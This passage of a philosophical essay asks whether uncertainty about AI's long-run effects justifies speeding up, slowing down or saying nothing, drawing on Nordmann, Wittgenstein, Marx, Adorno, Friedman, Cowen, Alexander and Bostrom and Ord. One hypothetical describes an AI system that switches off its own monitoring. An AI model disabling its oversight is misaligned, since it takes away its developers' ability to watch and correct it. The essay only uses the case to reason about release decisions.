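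Chappell also thinks the case for imprecise credences confuses whether we have a procedure for arriving at an exact credence with whether our evidence supports one credence best. Our evidence might do so even if we have no such procedure. But DiGiovanni argues that nothing in the evidence favours one exact number over many others, and the possibility that a correct number exists doesn't help us find it.

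He is more successful in showing that we can prefer one option without expecting better-informed people to agree. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Caspar Hare, two opaque bags hold tickets for two very different holidays, one in the mountains and one at the beach, and you find neither better. You don't know which ticket is in which bag, but the bag on the right also contains $20. You should take that bag, even though you know that you would have no preference once you saw the tickets, because $20 isn't enough to decide between the holidays. But only the money distinguishes the bags in this example, whereas speeding up AI and slowing it down differ in countless ways, and we have conflicting hints about many of them.

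Chappell proposes the value correlation thesis, which holds that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. Saving a life or giving people more freedom to pursue their own goals will sometimes turn out badly, but he thinks it would be odd to expect this as a rule. He considers the thesis common sense, like expecting the future to resemble the past.

A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" whose best guess is that starting a nuclear war would be good, because the survivors might become more peaceful or because aliens with better values might replace us. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's, or over a coin toss. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can settle why we should expect the sun to rise, and that we have to judge which claims are more credible. The commenter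 also pointed out that humanity's most visible effect on welfare may be the suffering of farmed animals. If so, the value correlation thesis might count in favour of human extinction, which Chappell doesn't advocate. He must therefore treat the thesis as one consideration among several, and DiGiovanni can reply that nobody knows how to weigh it against the others.

I think Chappell has the better argument about nuclear war, where nearly all the visible effects are terrible and the stories in its favour are weak. But his thesis helps much less in deciding how fast to develop AI. The visible effects of speeding up include cures for diseases and a higher risk of disaster, and these have to be weighed against each other before the thesis can be applied.

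### The weakest premise for AI

The normative premise is fairly secure, despite Thornley's counterexample, because it concerns only impartial preferences. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to many of the judgements people make about AI. A voter who wants her grandchildren to be safe isn't trying to add up the welfare of every creature that will ever live, so she doesn't need a view on aliens. DiGiovanni's conclusion also doesn't apply to Bostrom's calculation for people now alive, although that calculation has its own problems because its inputs are so uncertain.

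The conceptual premise is easier to challenge, since it is implausible that one stray distribution should cancel an otherwise overwhelming case. The pause example shows the same weakness, because the verdict depends on putting the lower end of the range at 0.45 instead of 0.51, a choice nobody could justify. DiGiovanni objects to arbitrary preferences, but a lack of preference can be just as arbitrary if it depends on where someone drew the boundary of a set. A softer rule would fix this, but it might not give an answer about AI, because we would still have to know roughly where the ranges lie.

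As DiGiovanni states it, the empirical premise is the weakest one for AI, because it covers every pair of actions. Suppose tests show that a powerful new system switches off its own monitoring. Its makers can release it today or spend six weeks repairing the fault. To be clueless about this choice, they would have to give serious weight to the possibility that human extinction would be an improvement, or that the repair would cause a larger disaster than the fault. The record of well-meant plans that backfired doesn't strongly support either possibility. The early warnings about AI may have backfired because they changed what many other people decided to do, but a repair to one system has fewer ways to backfire like that.

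The premise is much more convincing for a ten-year slowdown of the whole industry. That policy would work through governments, rival companies and public opinion, over a length of time for which AI forecasters have a poor record. It might also change who holds power when superintelligence arrives. An impartial person could reasonably be clueless about this policy and still prefer to repair the faulty system. Buhler is right that nobody has shown where the line between such cases falls, and many real decisions, including Anthropic's delay in training its next model, lie between the two.

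## The case for saying nothing about imagined futures

A person who is clueless about whether a ten-year slowdown of AI would be good or bad has considered the question and can't answer it. Someone who chooses silence claims that people shouldn't ask the question, because it has no clear meaning or because discussing it does harm. The difficulty of predicting the future isn't enough to justify silence, since people discuss hard questions all the time.

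Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) offers one defence of saying nothing about imagined futures. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were debating whether people should use it to live for ever, enlarge their minds or connect their brains to machines. He criticised both supporters and opponents for treating an incredible future as if it were on its way and then arguing about whether to welcome it.

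### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann first objects that enthusiasts drop the "if" from claims about the future, so that a remote possibility creates a duty to support research now. He considers it legitimate to say that if doctors could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But enthusiasts shorten this statement until anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing becomes an accomplice to murder.

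Extrapolation makes it easier to treat an imagined technology as a likely one. In 2002, paralysed patients using a brain–computer link could spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 at 40. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that similar progress might let them reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the patients were controlling a device by concentrating, and that no existing trend led from that to transmitting thoughts.

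He contrasts this with global warming. People first asked whether it was real and then what might slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

The same slide can occur in a calculation. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence includes one "if" explicitly, the probability p that the launch kills everyone. But it also assumes that a successful launch gives people another 1,400 years on average. Suppose instead that success does this only with probability r, and otherwise leaves them the 40 years they already had. Launching now then beats never launching when

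p < 1 − 40/(1,400r + 40(1 − r))

If r is 1, the threshold is Bostrom's 97 per cent. If r is 0.1, it falls to 77 per cent, and if r is 0.01, to 25 per cent. Anyone who moves from "superintelligence might cure ageing" to "every day of delay costs 170,000 lives" assumes that r is 1 without defending that assumption.

Nordmann also objects when speculators shift the burden of proof. He cites Bostrom's 2006 argument that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level machine intelligence is making a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines will arrive within 50 years. Nordmann compares this reasoning to a creationist's demand for equal treatment until biologists prove evolution absolutely, and calls the prospect of such machines incredible. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, and even an unlikely one can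 deserve consideration.

### The cost of attention

Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce and that speculation wastes it. While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, which sends current into the brain. The treatment relieves tremors and severe depression, but it can also change a patient's mood.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, argue that ethicists who work on irrelevant concerns have less time for other problems. They are replying to a nanotechnology book whose editors had argued that it is worse to be caught unprepared than to raise an irrelevant concern. Nordmann and Rip want someone to check whether a prediction is plausible before ethicists study its consequences. They also worry that fear of the most extreme visions could harm the reputation of ordinary research.

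The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether an issue is speculative is beside the point. In her view, ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether the issue is current or imagined. Preparing for a very unlikely outcome can be worthwhile if the outcome would be bad enough. She thought a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics.

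Her principle is sound, but it doesn't always favour the speculative topic. Suppose a committee has a year to spend on one of two problems. A medical device already in use will harm 1,000 patients, and the committee could spare 500 of them. A future technology has a 1 per cent chance of harming 10 million people, which is an expected 100,000. If early work would prevent 1 per cent of that expected harm, it would spare an expected 1,000 people and be the better choice. If it would prevent only 0.1 per cent, it would spare an expected 100, and the committee should work on the device. Early work may well be that ineffective, because the committee has to guess how a technology that doesn't exist yet will operate.

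Roache set aside Nordmann's further charge that the questions are unintelligible, remarking that this problem arguably doesn't exist. This leaves her reply incomplete, because high stakes can't make an unintelligible question worth asking.

Speculation can also be useful when the imagined technology never arrives. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, discuss artificial placentas, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. One writer imagined introducing them into societies with today's racial inequalities, where white women might choose whether to use them while doctors pressured black women into using them. The scenario draws attention to coercion in present-day maternity care. Johnson and Romanis ask authors who use such scenarios to make the scenarios' purpose clear and to avoid treating any technology as inevitable. *Dirty Hands,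 Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes the related point that speculative thinking about computing lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

Nordmann doesn't object to any of this. He thinks it is illuminating to ask people whether they would choose roughly the body and mind they have if they could choose any. We learn something about the people who answer, so nobody has to believe that they will ever have this choice. Grunwald, another contributor to the debate, says that the criticism of speculative ethics led to closer study of how ethical arguments depend on assumptions about the future. That is a more useful response than banning speculation or defending all of it.

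### Nowhere to stand

Nordmann's most ambitious charge is unintelligibility. He argues that anyone who asks what the future will bring, and then tries to evaluate the answer, has no standpoint from which to do so.

An evaluator might appeal to a fixed human nature, but there is little historical evidence for one. She might judge by the way things are now, but she is judging a future in which the present order is presumed gone. She might claim to know what is good for future people, which is paternalistic. Or she might not intervene and trust that the outcome will reflect people's own choices, but then she has given up making ethical judgements.

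Nordmann adds that people can't really imagine being something other than what they are. They can imagine improving a single trait, such as memory or strength, because they then treat a person like a product with adjustable settings. Improving human beings as a whole is harder to make sense of. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and whether they might start fighting one another.

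He proposes replacing "What will the future bring?" with "Why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" People can answer the second question from their present situation by asking how credible the promise is, whether the technology would solve a problem they recognise, and what the promise implies is wrong with their lives now. Suppose a company wants a town's land for a data centre and promises that AI will free everyone from work. The residents can ask what evidence supports the promise, who in the town wants to be free of work, and what they would lose if the company is wrong, without having to decide whether a world without work would be good.

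This is a good question, but Nordmann's reason for insisting on it is too strong. He concedes that people may have to evaluate other cultures, the past and imagined futures, and says they should do so knowing that others needn't share their values. That amounts to judging by present values with some modesty, so we have at least one standpoint from which to judge them. His objection to paternalism also assumes that there will be future people to patronise, so it doesn't count against opposing human extinction.

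### What AI has done to the three charges

Nordmann dismissed human-level machine intelligence as not credible. Only 19 years later, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's automated research intern make it impossible to dismiss the idea that way, though they don't show that machines can do everything people can.

His warning about the slide from "if" to "then" is still correct as a rule of reasoning, but it was never a good reason to ignore AI, because a flaw in an argument for a possibility doesn't make the possibility unlikely. The rule also has to be applied to each promise separately. An AI that can prove theorems needs only to reason, whereas one that cures ageing would also have to learn how human bodies respond to treatment, which may take years of trials. Success in mathematics therefore increases r somewhat but doesn't bring it close to 1.

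The complaint about wasted attention is now much weaker for advanced AI. Nordmann himself says that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether the scenario is the rationale for research that someone is already funding. Automated AI research easily passes this test, since OpenAI is already paying for it. Deciding whether to delay training the next model is both a current issue and a speculative one, so thinking about the future no longer has to take attention away from the present. The complaint still applies to more remote projects, such as drafting inheritance rules in 2026 for people who live 1,400 years, because a lawyer could almost certainly use that time better.

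No advance in AI could refute the charge of unintelligibility, because the charge isn't about what machines can do. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't let people judge the future from outside their own values. The charge fails against judgements about extinction or hunger, but it has some force against attempts to grade an entire way of life that differs from ours in most respects. Nordmann doesn't explain very clearly why such grading should fail, and Ludwig Wittgenstein had a better explanation.

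### Concepts and the facts they rely on

In notes published after his death, Wittgenstein suggested that our concepts depend on a kind of scaffolding of facts. If we imagine certain facts to be different, we can no longer imagine applying some of our concepts, because the rules for using them have no counterpart in the new circumstances.

He gives the example of a law made for human beings. A lawyer can work out what it implies for every case that normally comes up. But if the defendant is a creature completely unlike an ordinary person, the lawyer cannot decide whether it acted with evil intent. More evidence would not help, because the idea of evil intent relies on familiar facts about how people plan, hesitate, hide things and feel remorse, and those facts don't hold for this creature.

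The rule of one person, one vote also depends on facts, including the fact that nobody can become two people before an election. If a candidate could make a million copies of his own mind the night before, we couldn't work out from our present concept of democracy whether each copy gets a vote. Someone would have to make a new rule, and people could reasonably make different ones.

The possibility that our concepts won't apply to a transformed future is a much better reason to say nothing about it than unpredictability is. Two people who disagree about whether a society of copied minds would be democratic may both be using a word that no longer applies. More information about that society wouldn't help them, so their problem isn't ordinary ignorance.

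But people do extend their concepts when the facts change, as Wittgenstein recognised. Ventilators allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. The old concept of death did not settle whether such a patient was alive, so doctors and legislators worked out a new rule. A philosopher in 1900 could sensibly have declined to say whether the patient was dead, but it would have been evasive to decline to say whether being in agony would be bad for the patient.

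A change in the facts rarely makes all our concepts fail at once. Copying minds would make it hard to apply "vote", "heir" and perhaps "same person", but it needn't make it hard to apply "pain", provided the copies could be hurt in ways we recognise. Wittgenstein also says that there is no sharp boundary between normal circumstances and ones in which we lose our bearings completely. His argument therefore supports not using particular words in particular circumstances, and we have to look at each case to find out which words fail.

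### Recipes for future kitchens

Karl Marx had different reasons for saying little about the future he was trying to bring about. He declined to write detailed plans for it, which he called recipes for the cook-shops of the future. Other socialists of his century wrote many such plans. Charles Fourier set out the working day of his ideal community hour by hour, and Robert Owen specified the cooling-off periods for divorce. David Leopold, in *On Marxian Utopophobia*, notes that Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels thought socialists shouldn't make any such plans, and didn't merely dislike these ones. At times Engels suggested that people could properly say which features of existing society would vanish, but not what would replace them.

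Leopold finds three arguments for this refusal in their writings and rejects all of them.

One objection to blueprints is that they are undemocratic, because they take decisions away from the people who will have to live with the results. Engels wrote that a new generation would settle relations between the sexes for itself and wouldn't "care a damn" what his own generation thought. Leopold answers that a blueprint is like a guidebook. Visitors can ignore a guidebook's instruction to go up the Eiffel Tower, and having read it may help them choose.

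The comparison works less well for instructions to a machine than for a book. If developers told a superintelligence to build an ideal society from a detailed plan, later people might have no way to ignore the plan. Leopold could reply that the fault would lie in giving the plan so much power, not in writing it. That is right, so anyone who publishes a blueprint for a society with superintelligence should also say how people could abandon it.

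Another argument is that accurate blueprints are impossible. In 1881, Dutch socialists proposed that a congress in Zurich discuss which laws to pass once socialists came to power. Marx told them that the answer would depend entirely on circumstances nobody could know in advance. He pointed out that before 1789 the demands of the French middle class were well known, but no one in France had the least idea how it would carry them out. Leopold accepts that accurate plans are impossible but argues that inaccurate ones can still be useful. Someone who plans the next fifteen years of her life will fail to foresee a bereavement or a chance job offer, but the plan may still help her live more as she wants to.

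The last argument is that blueprints are unnecessary. Marx and Engels believed that the new society was already developing inside the old one, like a child in the womb, so workers had to deliver it but didn't have to design it. Leopold objects that they never identified anything in capitalism that would do the designing, and that people have little reason, after the twentieth century, to trust that something would. Yudkowsky's early optimism about AI was similar, in that he thought people only had to create superintelligent beings, who would then work out what was good.

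The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Leopold quotes, used Marx's metaphor to argue the opposite. Unless people write recipes for future kitchens, he said, "there's no reason to think we'll get food we like". Leopold adds that revolutionaries who were determined to transform society, but hadn't thought enough about what to put in its place, plausibly contributed to some of the disasters of the twentieth century. A bystander who declines to describe the future does little damage, but the same refusal is much more dangerous from people who are already changing society, as AI developers are.

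### The ban on images

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno held to a stricter version of Marx's refusal, which he compared to the biblical commandment against graven images. He explained why in *Something's Missing*, a conversation with his friend Ernst Bloch, a philosopher of hope (Bloch and Adorno, 1964).

Adorno thought that fulfilling a wish tends to remove what made it worth having. People once longed to see distant things, and then they got television, where they watched a singer rhyme about roses and moonlight. A picture of utopia invites the same disappointment, because it offers people a poor substitute for what they hoped for.

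He also thought that in a real utopia everything would change together, including what happiness and freedom are, so nobody can pick one of them, describe a society with plenty of it and call that the goal. This resembles Wittgenstein's point about concepts, but Adorno drew a further conclusion from the case of death. He believed that the idea of utopia makes no sense unless it includes an end to death, and that anyone who simply describes such a life is talking as if death did not exist. Unlike many critics of life extension, he wanted death abolished, but he objected to pretending that we can already picture the result.

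Adorno thought people could still judge. He held that although we don't know what the right society would be, we know exactly what is false in this one, and the false points towards what should replace it. His aphorism *Na moru* (1945) applies this to the question of what a free society should aim for. He dismissed the usual answers, such as fulfilling human potential or living a rich life, and said the only tender answer is the crudest one, that nobody should go hungry any more.

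The word "exactly" is too strong, though knowing that hunger is bad does rule out a future in which people starve, just as a patient can know that a tooth hurts without having a theory of perfect health. But suppose two futures are both free of hunger, fear and violence, and people in one live much as we do while people in the other have merged their memories. Adorno's method gives us no way to judge which is better, and he would presumably have accepted that.

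In his conversation with Bloch, Adorno admitted that the ban on describing utopia had costs. A goal that people may describe only in negative terms becomes vague, and the ban can discredit the hope itself. He thought this had happened in the communist states of the East, where the machinery of socialism had come to matter more than its purpose. He wanted someone to say concretely what existing productive capacity would already make possible, which requires no picture of a perfect world. Bloch went further and argued that Marx had refused to describe the future because there were too many utopian schemes at the time, and that people kept repeating his refusal after that reason was gone.

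By Bloch's test, the ban suits some kinds of talk about AI better than others. Promises of abundance are common, and a little more reticence about them would do no harm. But the organisers of the Vancouver workshop on good outcomes found few detailed proposals for the institutions of a society that doesn't need human labour, and a ban on describing such institutions would make that shortage worse.

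### Where silence is defensible

Silence is defensible about detailed pictures of life in a transformed society, but not about harms that our present concepts cover. Two invented cases test this distinction.

In the first, the director of an AI company says that its systems will do all the paid work in the country within ten years. A reporter asks how people will eat. The director replies that nobody can picture such a society, so the question is pointless. He is right that nobody can say what people will admire or how they will spend their afternoons, and a committee that tried to decide this for them would repeat Fourier's mistake. But hunger will be the same whether or not machines do the work. People who have no wages and own nothing will depend on what others give them, and someone has to design a system of incomes before the wages stop, so the director should answer the reporter's question.

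In the second, harder case, a firm plans to copy a willing worker's mind a thousand times, run the copies for a day and then delete them. The worker will wake up the next morning unharmed. Asking whether each deletion is a death may be like asking the question about the million votes. We developed our concept of death for creatures that have one body and leave no duplicate, and it may not determine an answer here until someone extends it.

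The firm can't treat that silence as permission. If the copies beg for more time or seem to be in distress, the word "cruelty" seems to apply, and whether it does depends partly on whether they feel anything. That question is clear enough, but nobody may be able to answer it yet, so it makes sense to suspend judgement. Making the copies is also a present decision, and people can ask Nordmann's question of why they should accept what the firm promises in return.

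The line is easy to apply to the missing incomes but hard to apply to the copies, because people can disagree about whether a present concept covers a new case. They can settle that only by describing the case and arguing about it, so anyone who wants to defend silence about the copies has to discuss them first.

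## What suspending judgement commits a person to

A person who has suspended judgement about superintelligence still has to vote, choose a job and decide where to invest her savings. Suspending judgement also brings commitments of its own, which she needs to defend even though she has taken neither side. People have used suspended judgement to argue for opposite policies.

### An attitude towards a question

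In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that people believe or reject claims but suspend judgement about questions. One piece of evidence is English grammar, since someone can believe that AI will be good for humanity but can suspend judgement only about whether it will. In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), Friedman adds that anyone who understands the question of what the earth's core is made of can suspend judgement about it, even if they have never heard of sulphur and so can't consider it as an answer. People can likewise suspend judgement about what life after superintelligence will be like, even though many possible answers haven't occurred to anyone.

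Friedman's more disputed claim is that suspending judgement includes some interest in finding the answer. An umpire suspends a match if she expects play to resume, and otherwise cancels it. Someone who suspends judgement likewise keeps the question on her agenda, though she needn't be working on it. A detective who has run out of leads can stay curious about how the thief escaped and notice new evidence. But a person who doesn't believe any answer and has no interest in the question is in what Friedman calls the null state, and hasn't suspended judgement.

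The philosopher Matt McGrath objects with the case of a manager who must judge whether to fire an employee. Better evidence will arrive next week, and the manager is afraid of jumping to a conclusion before then, so he makes himself lose interest in the question. McGrath thinks the manager is still suspending judgement, while Friedman thinks he is back in the null state if he has lost all interest. The disagreement matters little in practice as long as the manager has a reminder to return to the question.

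By Friedman's standard, a voter who decided in 2023 that nobody could tell whether AI would turn out well, and hasn't thought about it since, is not suspending judgement. *The Trap of Suspended Judgment*, an entry in the 2026 essay competition on cluelessness, adds that people who suspend judgement because they are clueless may have no idea when to resume judging, and sensibly says they need a plan for it. The essay is less convincing when it compares suspending judgement to staying out of a race, which guarantees that you won't win. Unlike losing a race, choosing a bad AI policy can harm a great many people.

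Friedman also thinks that suspending judgement is inappropriate when the question is defective. Someone who knows that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari shouldn't suspend judgement about what colour it was. Similarly, someone who thinks our concept of democracy doesn't determine whether a million copied minds each get a vote should stop looking for the answer and ask what rule to adopt.

### How the ancient sceptics lived

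The Pyrrhonists, a school of Greek sceptics, suspended judgement about nearly everything, and their critics thought nobody could live that way. Grgić (2016), in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, explains the objection as a dilemma: sceptics must either apply their scepticism to everyday life and do nothing at all, or act and so show that they have abandoned it.

Sextus Empiricus, whose books are the fullest surviving account of the school, replied that sceptics can act on how things appear to them without judging that things really are that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) lists the four guides to action he describes. Sceptics naturally perceive and think, they respond to bodily needs such as thirst, they follow traditions and customs, and they practise the skills they have learnt. A sceptical baker could therefore bake bread as her teacher showed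 her and attend the city's festivals without any view on whether bread is good for people or whether the gods exist.

This is a good reply to the charge that sceptics can't act, but it makes their actions depend on custom. An engineer at an AI company who suspends judgement about superintelligence and follows the customs of her workplace will help to train the next model. A medical regulator with exactly the same doubts who follows the customs of his workplace will refuse to approve a drug designed by AI until someone has tested it on patients. Custom is also a poor guide to new things, since nobody has had time to develop customs for them.

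Scholars disagree about whether Sextus was recommending conformity. Marchand, in *Sextus Empiricus et la politique*, suggests that Sextus's remarks about law and custom may only describe what people do, and that he wanted people to give up political theory for a more practical approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some scholars worry that suspending judgement about grave ethical problems is too easy. They also note that suspending judgement could be innovative where everyone else took a view for granted, as most ancient writers did about men and women. A sceptic could likewise question the AI industry's assumptions, such as that each model should be more capable than the last.

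Abstaining also doesn't make a person neutral in practice. Suppose a committee of five is considering a large training run, and two members support it, two oppose it and one abstains. If companies may train any model that the committee hasn't forbidden, a motion to forbid this one fails on a tied vote and the run goes ahead. If companies need a licence, a motion to grant one fails and the run doesn't go ahead. The abstaining member has the same doubts in both cases, but the rules determine which side benefits. Because companies are already developing more capable AI, a citizen who does nothing usually lets them continue.

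### Going ahead because nobody knows

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) starts from uncertainty about AI's effects and concludes that we should go ahead with it. He points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. It helped produce both the scientific revolution and the Wars of Religion, and Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions that AI will destroy humanity, because every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the distant future for long enough become too pessimistic, since it is easier to describe how everything could end than how a complicated new society would hold together.

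Cowen expects readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they have no idea whether it can land. He answers that they can't stay on the ground. Americans have lived through a long period of relative safety without radical technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they do about AI. He concludes that they should "take the plunge", since they may as well get something in return for the upheaval.

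Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander then considers three ways to repair Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the risk is low unless someone shows otherwise. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a risk close to 100 per cent, and that someone has to argue for one comparison over the other. Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. But anyone can make extinction look less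 likely by inventing more ways for the aliens to be friendly, so counting scenarios shows nothing about their probability. Finally, Cowen might be treating anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this to doctors who rejected precautions because there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people.

Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't make an outcome safe. But he also says that people who know nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Under this rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would have a total probability of 150 per cent, which is impossible because at most one of them can be true. Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for AI, and puts the chance of extinction at 33 per cent after thinking about the question at length.

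None of his three repairs includes Cowen's claim that the quiet period will end anyway, and Cowen's argument depends mainly on that claim. If it is true, people are choosing between two dangerous futures, and they still need a reason to prefer the one with AI. Cowen offers several, including the benefits of cheap intelligence, AI's help with other dangers and the advantage of keeping America ahead of China. He also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. These are medium- and long-term predictions, which he says nobody is good at making.

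He could reply that he is agnostic only about particular scenarios and confident about the overall balance, like the chess spectator who can't predict Kasparov's moves but expects him to win. This is reasonable, but it is no longer radical agnosticism. Yudkowsky and Soares can use the same defence, since they claim to know the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

### Who has to prove what

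Uncertainty can also be a reason to stop. The introduction printed with Cowen's essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, as saying that companies shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". But according to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen thinks the people who fear that AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and are too willing to reduce freedom for the sake of a risk that is far from certain.

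Hinton and Cowen could agree about how little anyone knows and still disagree about policy, because each one's argument depends on a premise that doesn't follow from uncertainty. Hinton's premise is that developers should wait until someone shows that AI is controllable, while Cowen's is that they may continue until someone shows that it is too dangerous.

Simple figures show where a burden of proof might come from. Suppose that building a system is worth +1 if it is safe and −100 if it causes a disaster, and that waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability of disaster, building has an expected value of

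(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

Building is better than waiting only if p is below about 1 per cent. Someone whose credences range from 0.5 to 20 per cent gets expected values from about +0.5 to −19, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to build. In that case, the developer must wait if it has to show that the system is safe, but it may go ahead if its critics have to show that the system is too dangerous.

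If Cowen is right that waiting also does harm, and we give it a value of −30, building is better at every probability in her range, because even its worst value, −19, is higher than −30. Her uncertainty about AI has not changed, but she has accepted a claim about the alternative. A person who rejects that claim, or thinks that war and rivalry would be just as likely with AI, has no reason to follow Cowen.

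Societies place the burden of proof on different parties in different cases. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. Medicines regulators place it on the manufacturer because a dangerous drug can injure thousands of people before anyone notices. By this reasoning, developers should bear the burden when a mistake could kill everyone, and critics should bear it when a company wants to release a slightly better translation program.

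Precaution still can't settle the matter alone. Nobody has shown that delay is safe either, as Bostrom's example of dying patients illustrates, so a rule against every option that hasn't been proven safe would forbid both building and waiting. Someone has to choose which option is the default. A person who suspends judgement about the outcome can't avoid this choice, and she needs reasons for it that don't assume the outcome would be good or bad.

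### The reversal test

People may treat the present course as the default only because they are used to it. In *Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for the present state of affairs. One source of the bias is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Bostrom and Ord cite an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72 per cent of participants chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

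Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something and also bad to decrease it, she has to explain why the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. If she can't, we have reason to suspect the bias. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people who think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence would also object to lowering it, so they have to explain why the present level is better than those close to it, which is unlikely to be true by chance.

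A preference for the present can pass the test. Evolution has probably brought the size of the human heart close to the best size for the body. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement, even if metric ones are better, because switching would be expensive. A change may also risk large losses for a small gain. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could never have foreseen literature or humour. Alexander uses the same ancestor to make the opposite point, because he imagines a cleverer species replacing it. Which comparison fits superintelligence depends largely on whether people would gain the new abilities themselves.

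The test poses a problem for anyone who thinks that both faster and slower AI development would be worse. The present speed results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it as the best one, so it would be a coincidence if it were ideal. But the test doesn't show whether to speed up or slow down. It also doesn't apply to a person who has suspended judgement about both changes, since she hasn't called either bad. It becomes relevant if she then votes against every proposal to change the speed, because she is acting as if the present speed were best.

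### Reversing the change twice

Someone might admit that the present state isn't the best one but still resist changing it because of the cost and disruption. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test for such cases. They imagine that a chemical has contaminated a city's water and will gradually damage everyone's intelligence. Nobody can remove it, so doctors offer a safe treatment that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would accept it. Years later, engineers find a way to clean the water, which will leave the treated citizens cleverer than they were before the contamination. Someone who objects to raising intelligence in an ordinary city, but wouldn't put the chemical back to prevent this gain, apparently doesn't think that greater intelligence is bad, so their objection looks like status quo bias.

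The same test applies to AI. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories and halves the speed of AI development, and a government subsidises research to restore the old speed. When the factories reopen, AI will develop faster than before unless the government ends the subsidy. A voter who approved of the subsidy and would now keep it has some reason to favour faster development today. A voter who would end it is being consistent, and the test gives no grounds for calling her biased. The test can also be reversed, with an invention that doubles the speed and a tax that brings it back down. A voter who would keep the tax after the invention stopped working would have a reason to favour slower development today.

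The double test is better at exposing inconsistency than at finding the right answer. The citizens' refusal to put the chemical back could be status quo bias, because by then they would be used to being cleverer. The test also does not apply to someone who has no view at any stage.

### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann thinks the reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing enhancement. He also complains that the test reverses the burden of proof, because people who don't want to prepare for enhancement have to justify themselves. He made the same complaint about Bostrom's case for considering intelligent machines. Finally, he objects to the test's picture of a human being as a collection of parameters that people can adjust one at a time.

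The charge of a false choice is mistaken, because Bostrom and Ord let people defend the present on grounds of cost or risk without claiming it is perfect. Nordmann himself concedes that the charge doesn't straightforwardly apply to the double test.

His complaint about the burden of proof is right about some people. A taxpayer who won't fund enhancement research because she doubts it will work hasn't taken a position on whether greater intelligence would be bad, so she has nothing to explain. But someone who says that both more and less intelligence would be bad has made two claims, and it is fair to use the test to ask for her reasons without requiring her to prove that enhancement is harmful.

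The objection about parameters is the most useful of the three. Suppose a village school closes at half past three and the last bus leaves at four. Closing an hour later would strand the children, and closing an hour earlier would leave them waiting longer. Half past three is the best time only because the bus company planned around it, and changing both timetables might suit everyone better. People's abilities also depend on one another and on the society around them, so raising or lowering one alone may do harm. Bostrom and Ord could treat this harm as a cost of transition, but this dependence means that their test reveals little when someone varies one quantity and holds everything else fixed.

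"The speed of AI" has this defect. A person might want companies to train more capable models more slowly, hospitals to adopt existing models faster and safety research to grow as quickly as possible. If someone asks her whether AI should go faster or slower, she may well say neither and could give a good explanation.

### Whether acting teaches more than waiting

People who act on their best guesses might learn from the results, while those who suspend judgement and do nothing stay ignorant. *The Learning Trap* (2026), another entry in the cluelessness competition, tests this idea with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. The software engineer who submitted them chose the line of argument from several the model proposed, and reproduced the results.

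In the main simulation, an agent faces ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. It makes 500 choices, and after trying a project it gets a rough indication of that project's value. The essay compares four kinds of agent over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Starts with exact credences and updates them | about 661 |
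| Free-picking | Has imprecise credences and picks at random among options that nothing else clearly beats | about 670 |
| Defaulting | Has the same imprecise credences but takes the safe option unless a project is clearly better | 0 |
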